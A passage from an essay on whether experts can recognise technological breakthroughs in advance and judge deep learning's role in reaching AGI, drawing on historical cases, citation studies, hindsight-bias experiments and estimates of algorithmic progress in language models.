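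Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly. The table contains only two clear successes for the rule. Even if only 22 percent of large gains on shared benchmarks marked lasting breakthroughs, the chance of getting two out of two would still be about 5 percent (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The cases are also famous, and the people who chose them already knew how they turned out. Many other papers have beaten a benchmark by a wide margin and then faded, and the table omits them.

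The table gives even less support for the reverse rule, that a technique without a big win can be ignored. Backpropagation went 26 years before it had a win as clear as AlexNet's.

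## Do other technologies show that breakthroughs go unrecognised?

AI's history has too few cases to show how well experts recognise breakthroughs, so people often look to other technologies. The best-known argument of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued that major technologies often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people building them.

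### Yudkowsky's argument

The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

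Yudkowsky uses history to argue that experts often don't notice a coming breakthrough in time. He thinks that when an expert says a technology is fifty years away, this usually means only that the expert doesn't see how to build it. That can be just as true two years before the technology arrives.

Suppose the odds are 1 to 4 that a technology is two years away rather than fifty. If 90 percent of experts would call it distant in either case, hearing an expert say so leaves the odds at 1 to 4. If 90 percent would say so when it was fifty years away but only 45 percent when it was two, the odds fall to 1 to 8. An expert's pessimism is therefore evidence that a technology is distant only to the extent that experts become less pessimistic as it gets closer.

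Yudkowsky adds that progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else will be even more surprised. Researchers also tend to judge difficulty by their present tools. He estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. If he is right, a researcher who sees no serious rival to deep learning can't conclude from this alone that one is decades away.

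### The Wright brothers

According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew on 17 December 1903.

The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908. Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* quotes him as saying that "men would not fly for 50 years", and he added that the experience had put him off making predictions. But he was recalling a private remark from seven years earlier, and the number differs between accounts. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that flight "would not be within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years.

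All these versions refer to the summer of 1901, when the brothers' new glider had produced too little lift. Wilbur was much more hopeful in public that September, in a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography* lists its publication that December. He said engineers had already partly solved the problems of wings and engines, and that once somebody had also worked out how to balance and steer, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He was too optimistic about the wings, which the brothers had to redesign that winter, but right about control. His remark to Orville sounds more like discouragement than a considered forecast.

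Outsiders did worse. In October 1903, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years, according to IFLScience. The Wrights flew about two months later, but hardly anyone noticed. By October 1905 they could stay in the air for half an hour, yet American Heritage reports that they were still unknown to the press and public. In May 1908, Scientific American wrote that "there can be no further doubt" of their claims, according to a chronology by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Smithsonian Magazine says the world did not fully understand what they had achieved until 1909, when Wilbur flew over Manhattan.

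This delay is better evidence of an unrecognised breakthrough than the fifty-year remark, because the machine already worked. But the brothers were partly responsible for the delay. They did not fly from October 1905 until 1908, and they kept their design private while they looked for buyers.

### Fermi and Rutherford

In a nuclear chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. In early 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi told his colleague Leo Szilard that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

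The philosopher Toby Ord tells this story in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, but he adds in a footnote that another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked Fermi what he meant by "remote". Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi replied that a ten percent chance of dying isn't remote. The conversation comes from Szilard's later recollections, so the wording may not be exact. Yudkowsky also recalled Fermi saying that nuclear power was fifty years away, but admitted he had lost the source, so it's best not to rely on that claim.

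Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that ten percent may have been a reasonable estimate. Events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten, so nobody can judge a forecaster from a single one. Fermi had doubted that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits, which nobody had yet measured. Within weeks, his group and Szilard's each found that it does, and Fermi began working towards a reactor.

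A commenter on Aird's post objected that the listener hears "remote possibility" and not the number. This is a fair point about public debate, where a badly worded forecast can mislead people as much as a wrong one. The objection is a reason to ask experts for probabilities, but it doesn't show that experts can't estimate them.

Ord's other nuclear case is Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in a speech on 11 September 1933. Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to do it, and Ord writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. Ord adds in a footnote that historians disagree about the exact timing and about how much Szilard had worked out, and that Rutherford may have been trying to hide a potential weapon.

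According to The Times's report of the speech, Rutherford was discussing experiments that bombarded atoms with protons. He was right that this was a hopeless source of power. He was still badly wrong about atomic energy in general, but he was not proved wrong overnight. Szilard's idea needed an element that released extra neutrons, and nobody knew of a suitable one until after the discovery of uranium fission in December 1938, so the first reactor came nine years after Rutherford's speech.

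Aird thought Szilard's annoyance made Rutherford's mistake less surprising. A commenter replied that the annoyance makes technology look even harder to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his denial to provoke the discovery. Aird partly agreed.

### Why a list of failures doesn't give a failure rate

Aird agrees with Ord that nobody should bet their life on a confident dismissal by experts, but he objects to the evidence. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all draw on the same few cases, perhaps because they influenced one another or because clear failures are hard to find. More importantly, they probably chose these cases because the forecasts had failed.

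An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose experts gave an opinion on 1,000 proposed technologies, and someone checked ten years later which had arrived:

| Experts' opinion | Arrived within ten years | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed it | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Took it seriously | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Experts had dismissed 9 of the 15 technologies that arrived (60 percent), so a historian of breakthroughs could truthfully say that experts had missed most of them. But 891 of the 900 dismissals (99 percent) were right. The experts' opinions were also useful, because the technologies they took seriously were six times as likely to arrive as those they dismissed (6 percent against 1 percent).

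If there were 9 correct dismissals instead of 891 and everything else stayed the same, the dismissals would be right only half the time, but a book about famous failures would contain the same nine stories. Aird similarly argues in a footnote that anyone looking for four bad forecasts would be almost as likely to find them if experts were right 99 percent of the time as if they were right 1 percent of the time.

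The list still has some value, because it gives a minimum for the share of breakthroughs that people missed, which is the first column of the table. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented that if there have been only 100 important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised almost everyone, then at least 2 percent of important technologies did. We can't work out from this minimum how often a dismissal is right, because that also depends on the 891.

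Even a one percent chance that experts are wrong can justify preparation if the technology could kill a great many people, as Rabi's reply to Fermi suggests. Ord's practical conclusion therefore doesn't require experts to be wrong often.

### Sudden jumps in technological progress

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, took a more systematic approach. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for records that arrived much earlier than past progress would have suggested. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 200/2 = 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

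The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and there were 88 such jumps in all, which came from 63 events. In many cases the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century from a clear trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
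- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental missiles
- a high-temperature superconductor

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a jump of this kind. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

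The study measures departures from a trend, which aren't always important. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. Some important inventions also produced no jump. The Wrights' first aeroplane doesn't count as one because it was slow. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, from a British jet in 1956. AlexNet doesn't count as a jump either, although image-recognition researchers recognised its importance at once.

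A jump can also be predictable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that an unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic, far faster than the aeroplanes of the 1950s. Anyone who saw that the range of rockets was growing quickly could have predicted a huge increase in the Atlantic speed record. Similarly, aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years before the first non-stop transatlantic flight, but their speed couldn't affect the record until one had enough range to cross. Several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize by then, so the flight was hardly a surprise.

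Nuclear weapons support Yudkowsky's view much better. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that by the time people understood such weapons were possible, it was already worth spending enormous sums to develop them.

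High-temperature superconductors also surprised specialists, but they recognised the breakthrough almost immediately. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists had understood a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, researchers found a superconductor that worked above 90 kelvin. The discovery of related materials in 1986 had already set off a rush of research, and it soon won a Nobel Prize.

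Kokotajlo suggested checking how many of AI Impacts' jumps had surprised experts at the time, which can't be determined from the existing counts. The check would be useful because the group chose its trends without looking for failed forecasts.

### Papers that sleep for decades

A "sleeping beauty" is a scientific paper that attracts few citations for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied about 22 million papers from more than a century of research. They gave each one a "beauty coefficient":

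B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

where c_t is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication, and ℓ_t is a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year. The sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that gets no citations for 50 years and then 100 in year 50 has the line ℓ_t = 2t, so it scores 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,450. That would put it among the 15 highest scores in the study.

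The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances stick to surfaces. Citations to that paper and to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis didn't take off until 2002. Ke and colleagues found that scores form a continuous range with a long tail, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Chance alone doesn't explain the tail. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping the order in time, the highest score was 30, compared with 1,722 for one paper in the real data.

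The scores don't measure how often scientists miss important work. A famous idea may attract few citations because people learn it from textbooks, or because few papers deal with its subject. Number 14 on the list is a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen that questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete. It counts as asleep until 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply the year it appeared, and The New York Times reported on it. Citations can also rise because far more papers are published now. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between periods and fields can be misleading. A valuable paper that nobody has rediscovered doesn't appear as a sleeping beauty.

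*Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) dealt with some of these problems by comparing each paper's citations with the average for its field in the same year. Among about 5.4 million papers from 1980 to 1990, it found 315 with delayed recognition, or about one in 17,000, and 2,130 "hot papers", which became popular early and then faded.

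We can't divide one number by the other to estimate how often important papers go unnoticed, because neither group includes work that was popular early and stayed popular. But the delayed papers did matter, ending up with 5.5 times the average citation impact in their fields, compared with 2.6 times for a sample of the hot papers.

Bornmann and colleagues also looked for ways to identify these papers in advance. Hot papers had 4.8 authors on average, while delayed papers had 2.6 and randomly chosen papers 2.7. Delayed papers resembled random papers in several other ways, and the team concluded that delayed recognition is probably unpredictable. But they tested only features such as the numbers of authors, pages and references, so an expert who read the papers might have made better predictions.

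### Unrecognised or unrecognisable?

History clearly shows that even important technologies can surprise most people, including experts who don't work on them. Whether this happens often is less certain, because neither the famous cases nor the two kinds of data give a rate. To measure the rate, someone would have to collect forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then count both the successes and the failures.

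The stronger claim that nobody could have recognised these technologies in advance has much less support. In 1901, Wilbur Wright publicly named control as the main problem left to solve. Anyone who knew that the brothers' 1902 glider could be steered reliably had good reason to expect powered flight soon. After the neutron experiments of 1939, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed that August, more than three years before the first reactor and six years before Hiroshima. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Most people knew nothing of the bomb because governments kept it secret. As Aird notes, even Harry Truman wasn't told about it while he was vice president.

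So there were warnings, but they came only a few years ahead and reached few people. The cases suggest that asking researchers what is still missing is more useful than asking how long it will take. Wilbur's estimate of fifty years was useless, but his account of the remaining problems would have helped anyone following his progress. Similarly, a critic of deep learning who names a missing ability gives others something to check, even if the critic's date for AGI is badly wrong.

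Some sleeping beauties come closer to being breakthroughs that nobody could have recognised at the time. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80 percent received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?* reports that Anthony van Raan, who coined the term, found that more than half of the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry and engineering were oriented towards applications. Many of these papers may have been overlooked because nobody had a use for them yet.

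William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a way to make graphite oxide in 1958. By Ke and colleagues' measure, their paper drew little attention until 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite oxide then became a convenient starting material for making similar sheets in bulk. A chemist in 1958 could have seen that the method worked well, but could not have known that it would matter for graphene.

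## Can a technique's role be judged before the breakthrough is complete?

Deep learning's role in AGI may be as hard to see today as graphite oxide's use for graphene was in 1958. Someone who says it is too early to judge that role could mean that nobody can describe it yet, that nobody can know it yet, or only that it is hard to estimate. Philosophers have argued for the first two claims, but neither argument rules out assigning a probability to AGI using a technique that already exists, so the real difficulty is estimation.

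### Descriptions that depend on the future

"The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last. The philosopher Arthur Danto used this example in 1962 to explain what he called narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to a later one. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and immediately writes it down. The Chronicler would record Isaac Newton's birth like any other. He would record every detail of the revolt in Prague that set off the war, but couldn't record that a thirty-year war had begun.

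Histories of technology contain many narrative sentences. "Eight researchers published the basis of ChatGPT in June 2017" is one, and "deep learning was the core ingredient of the first AGI" may turn out to be another.

*What did Danto show?*, a recent philosophy paper, separates two reasons why an event's importance can stay unclear even to someone with perfect information. Sometimes the facts aren't settled yet. When an animal population splits in two, whether a new species has begun depends on what happens over many generations. In other cases the facts are there, but people lack the concept they need to recognize their importance. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick searched a Welsh valley for fossils for hours without noticing the scored rocks and perched boulders left by a glacier. Darwin later wrote that these signs were as plain as the remains of a burnt-down house.

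Deep learning's role could be unclear both because nobody has settled what the first AGI will contain and because today's networks may already show something important that researchers have no concept for.

The paper concludes that this has little practical importance. Everyone knows that some explanations have to wait, and we usually get better concepts by investigating with the ones we have. It matters even less for forecasting, because most narrative sentences have a counterpart in the future tense. In 1618, someone could have understood the claim "this war will last thirty years" and given it a 2 percent chance. On Danto's view of time, the claim wasn't yet true or false, but the same holds for claims about tomorrow's football match, and people bet sensibly on those. "Deep learning will provide much of the first AGI's capability" is the same kind of claim, and we already have the concepts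 needed to understand it.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper attacked theories that claim to have found laws of history, such as Marxism. His argument, quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper found the claim about scientific knowledge convincing in itself, because if we could say today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

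In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a version that he credits to Popper. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that the prediction can't come true, because he has just invented the wheel himself. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since part of predicting it is working it out.

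Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's argument is true only by definition. It compares Popper to a professor who tells students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can answer a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is correct, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions a milder reply, that some people predicted television early in the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. The Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted an easier way to move heavy stones.

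A simpler reason we can judge deep learning's role in advance is that it already exists. Asking whether AGI will use deep learning is like asking, after the invention of the wheel, whether the fastest vehicle a century later will have wheels. A forecaster who can't imagine a jet engine can still allow for the possibility that someone will invent something unforeseen.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that some radically new idea, which she can't describe, will transform AI before AGI arrives. She gives deep learning a 95 percent chance of providing much of AGI's capability if that doesn't happen, and a 50 percent chance if it does. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, which she can calculate without knowing what the idea is.

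The 50 percent estimate is the least well supported number in this calculation. The biggest new ideas since 2012, including the transformer, have extended deep learning, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But those ideas mostly came from people who worked on deep learning, so they are weaker evidence about an idea from somewhere else. The evidence is thin, as it is in many fields of forecasting, but that doesn't make an estimate logically impossible.

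Popper also accepted that his argument still allows social scientists to predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. "If computation keeps getting cheaper and no better method appears, the first AGI will use deep learning" is a prediction of that sort. But his argument does rule out predicting in detail how deep learning will work together with an ingredient that nobody has thought of yet.

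### Hindsight

Past breakthroughs are an imperfect guide for this estimate because people who know an outcome are poor judges of how things looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on this in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British officers were used to fighting on plains. One group, chosen at random, read only this. Four other groups read the same passage with one extra sentence saying how the war had ended, and each of these groups got a different ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the information in the passage.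 These were the average answers of the English-speaking students:

| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons like these. The reported ending seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and its odds roughly doubled.

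Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff points out that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another victory. So in a second experiment he told students to answer as if they didn't know the ending. Being told the ending still raised their estimate of its likelihood by 9.2 points. The increase was 8.7 points when other students guessed the answers of people who hadn't known the ending. The students either didn't notice the effect or couldn't undo it.

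Fischhoff also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Its average rating was 4.28 among students who didn't know the ending, 5.78 among those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. This result matters most for the history of techniques. Readers who know that transformers succeeded will notice that "Attention Is All You Need" mentions plans to extend them to images and audio. If capsule networks had won instead, the same readers might have passed over that line and found signs of future success in the capsule paper.

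Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success was a 2021 study of 890 people, which had an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and the failures were in 2024 and 2025. The 2021 study deserves more weight than a simple count would give it because it was large, and psychologists have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies. But the exact size of the effect reported in 1975 may not be reliable.

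People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to outcomes they believed had happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see the past as unsurprising may face many surprises in the future. The best protection is to write down a dated, numerical forecast before the result is known.

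### Dividing the credit

Even a historian with no hindsight bias would have trouble saying how much a technique contributed, because its value depends on what surrounds it. Suppose a system's performance depends on a technique, A, and on scale:

| Components | Performance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A alone | 1 |
| Scale alone | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

If A comes first, it raises performance from 0 to 1, and scale then adds the other 9. If scale comes first, it adds 2, and A then adds 8. The finished system is the same either way, but A seems to deserve 10 percent of the credit in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

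Removing each component in turn from the finished system doesn't show how much each contributed, because this method counts their joint contribution twice. Performance falls by 8 without A and by 9 without scale. Those losses total 17, although the whole system's performance is only 10.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such gains, which was to average what each component adds over every possible order. With two components there are two orders, so:

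A's share = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 2) = 4.5

Scale's share = ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (10 − 1) = 5.5

These shares add up to 10. They can also be calculated another way. A and scale together produce 7 more than the sum of what they produce separately (10 − 1 − 2 = 7), and each component's share is what it produces alone plus half of that 7.

Shapley's method is fair in a precise sense, but it requires a list of components, and the list affects the answer. Suppose "scale" consists of chips and data, and neither is any use without the other. The three components can be added in six orders. A adds 8 in the two orders where it comes last and 1 in the other four, so its share is (2 × 8 + 4 × 1)/6, or about 3.3. Chips and data also get about 3.3 each. A's share has fallen by more than a quarter because scale was counted as two components instead of one.

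Real breakthroughs have many components. Little in AlexNet's design was new, so in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, wrote the software for GPUs, and built the services that ImageNet used to find and label its pictures. He says AlexNet's three creators did the "final assembly". A commenter compares this with James Watt's steam engine, which leaked steam until John Wilkinson adapted a technique for boring cannons to make a cylinder that fitted the piston closely.

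Karpathy is right that histories neglect this work, but the example with A and scale shows the danger of overcorrecting. The chips of 2012 would have existed without AlexNet, and most programs that ran on them recognised images much less well. Once the last component is in place, it can seem like the cause of the whole breakthrough and the earlier ones like mere preparation.

In the same example, a technique's value can be invisible for years. Before large computers exist, researchers can observe only that A raises performance from 0 to 1. They can't observe the gain of 8, because it is the difference between two systems that nobody can build yet. A sensible researcher might drop A for something that raises performance to 1.5 immediately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model of this, in which better algorithms increase an AI system's capability only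 while there is enough training computation to make use of them. In that model, even a much better algorithm can have no effect until hardware improves.

### Verdicts that changed after the event

Researchers have tried to measure these contributions in language models, and their conclusions keep changing even though the models already exist. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 needed 1/22,000 of the computation that 2012 methods would have needed for the same result.

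Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those inventions. They swapped parts of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same error. Most swaps changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. To reach a modest error target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. Multiplying the effects of the separate improvements gives 21.7, so some of those effects overlapped.

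The gap widened at a stricter target, where the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the larger training runs of 2017, where it implied a gap of about 77 times. For the still larger runs of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. Balancing parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their contributions should be compared by logarithm. By that measure, using the transformer at ever larger scale accounts for 72 percent of the gain.

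Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Many recent models are transformers with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume this doubles efficiency at any size. If developers keep this design and only train larger versions of it, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, which counts as rapid algorithmic progress. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so measuring against that baseline shows no progress.

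Ho now largely agrees. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from scaling up a few earlier ideas. But Ho also criticises Gundlach and colleagues for extrapolating from small experiments across five orders of magnitude. The version of the study that Ho discusses gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 arithmetic operations, while the revised version gives 3,360-fold at about 10^22. Some of that difference is due to the smaller amount of computation, but it also supports Ho's criticism, because extending a line so far turns a slight change in its slope into a huge difference in the result.

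Researchers have spent years learning how to get the best from large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs. They also acknowledge that tuning the LSTMs thoroughly at every size might have narrowed the gap.

A different experiment found that most of the improvement came from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined seven model designs from 2019 to 2025 with seven collections of training text from the same years. Better data had improved efficiency 12-fold, and better models only 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated the gain from data at no more than about threefold. The two studies used different measures: one used scores on easy tests, the other prediction error. Patel and Han's earliest model, GPT-2, was also already a transformer, so their experiment couldn't capture the biggest architectural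 change in Gundlach and colleagues' study.

Patel and Han think work on models mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible by preventing gradients from exploding and memory from running out. They compare a small model to a sailboat and a large one to a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster but can carry thousands of tons through rough water. Experiments with small models don't measure this benefit, because small models rarely had those problems with gradients and memory.

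Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three sources that seem to agree that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But two of them concern training efficiency and the third concerns the efficiency of running a finished model, so each could be right or wrong independently of the others.

### What a technique did and what could have replaced it

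The transformer was clearly central to the language models of the past eight years. Whether another design could have filled that role is a separate question. Suppose a system that combines technique A with scale scores 10. Removing A lowers the score by 8, while replacing it with technique B lowers it by only 1. The existence of B doesn't change how much A contributed to the system that people built.

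In image recognition, Google researchers showed in 2020 that a transformer trained on hundreds of millions of images could beat convolutional networks, and many people concluded that attention was the reason. In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues at Meta retrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, with the methods that researchers by then used for transformers. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.1 to 78.8 percent with no change to its design. The team then updated the design without adding attention and reached 82.0 percent, while a comparable transformer scored 81.3. Nearly half of the improvement came from the training methods, which earlier comparisons had not separated from the architecture. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and these matched transformers that had used similar amounts of computation.

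The evidence from language is less one-sided. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, keeps a running memory as an LSTM does. A version with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. The next year, researchers at Nvidia trained versions with 8 billion parameters on the same text as a transformer. Mamba did as well on many tasks but worse on those that required copying from the context or learning from examples in it. A hybrid of Mamba and a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. So attention seems to contribute something that a running memory doesn't easily replace, though language models may need much less attention than they use.

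None of this shows that the alternatives were available in 2017. The people who built Mamba and improved ResNet-50 had learned from years of work on transformers. We can roughly estimate how long the lack of a transformer would have delayed progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the LSTM's disadvantage at a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of computation, and cite an estimate that the computation used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, making up a factor of 77 takes log 77/log 4.1, or about 3.1 years. The delay could have been shorter, because somebody might have found a better recurrent network. It could also have been longer, because an LSTM has to process tokens one after another, which wastes much of a GPU's capacity. Investors also might not have paid for that growth in computation if the results had been worse.

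All the alternatives to the transformer in these comparisons, including the LSTM, are layered networks trained by gradient descent. The comparisons therefore suggest that deep learning could have succeeded without the transformer, but they aren't evidence about whether AI could have succeeded without deep learning.

### What researchers can test in advance

Researchers can find out whether a technique matters in existing systems and whether it becomes more or less valuable as the other components improve, but they can't test it together with a component that nobody has invented.

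In an ablation, researchers remove one component, retrain the system and measure how much worse it performs. They must also retune the rest of the system, because developers usually tune it to suit the component, and it may do badly only because those settings no longer fit. For example, researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent was much worse for training transformers than Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues could hardly get plain stochastic gradient descent to work when each step averaged over more than 128 examples, but they cite a 2025 study that found only a small difference with the right settings. A good ablation should also try the best available substitute, because removing a component without replacing it doesn't show whether something else could do the same job.

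Removing one component at a time misses how components interact. Testing every combination would fully solve this, but ten components have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, each of which needs its own training run. This is practical only with small models, which may not show the effects that matter most.

Measuring a gain at several model sizes therefore helps, because it shows whether the gain grows. Suppose a new technique needs twice as much computation as the old one in a small model, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. It matches the old technique after one tenfold increase and is eight times as efficient after four. Anyone who tested only the small model would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such techniques exist, and warn that limits on computation could therefore prevent researchers from discovering improvements as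 well as from using them.

The transformer's growing advantage, however, was visible even in quite small models. In the first version of the study, the largest training runs used about 10^18 operations. A good graphics card of 2017, performing 3 trillion useful operations a second, could have completed one in about four days. A transformer with older parts also improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one. So a research group in 2017 could probably have discovered that the gap with LSTMs was widening if it had looked, but it couldn't have been sure that the trend would continue through several more tenfold increases.

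Such a trend can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve with size and advised developers to use most of any extra computation for larger models and relatively little for more data. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected this advice. The two rules work about equally well in the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only in larger models. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models, parameters that the team had left out of its count, and a setting that should have changed with model size. Testing at several sizes is much better than testing at one, but the forecast becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

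Researchers can also check whether a gain transfers to new data and tasks. Patel and Han tested a grid of model designs and training texts, and the benefit of a better design mostly didn't depend on the text. Adding one number for the design and another for the text explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, which leaves at most 12 percent for noise and the effects of particular pairings.

Their tests were narrow, though, consisting mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than a small set of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Given the tests, this didn't surprise Patel and Han. A programming test might have ranked the two collections differently. Anyone testing whether a technique is general enough for AGI would need far more varied tasks, such as controlling a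 robot or learning a subject over several months. They should also choose the tasks before seeing any results, because afterwards they could easily pick ones that make a favourite technique look general.

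## How far do AGI forecasts assume that deep learning will suffice?

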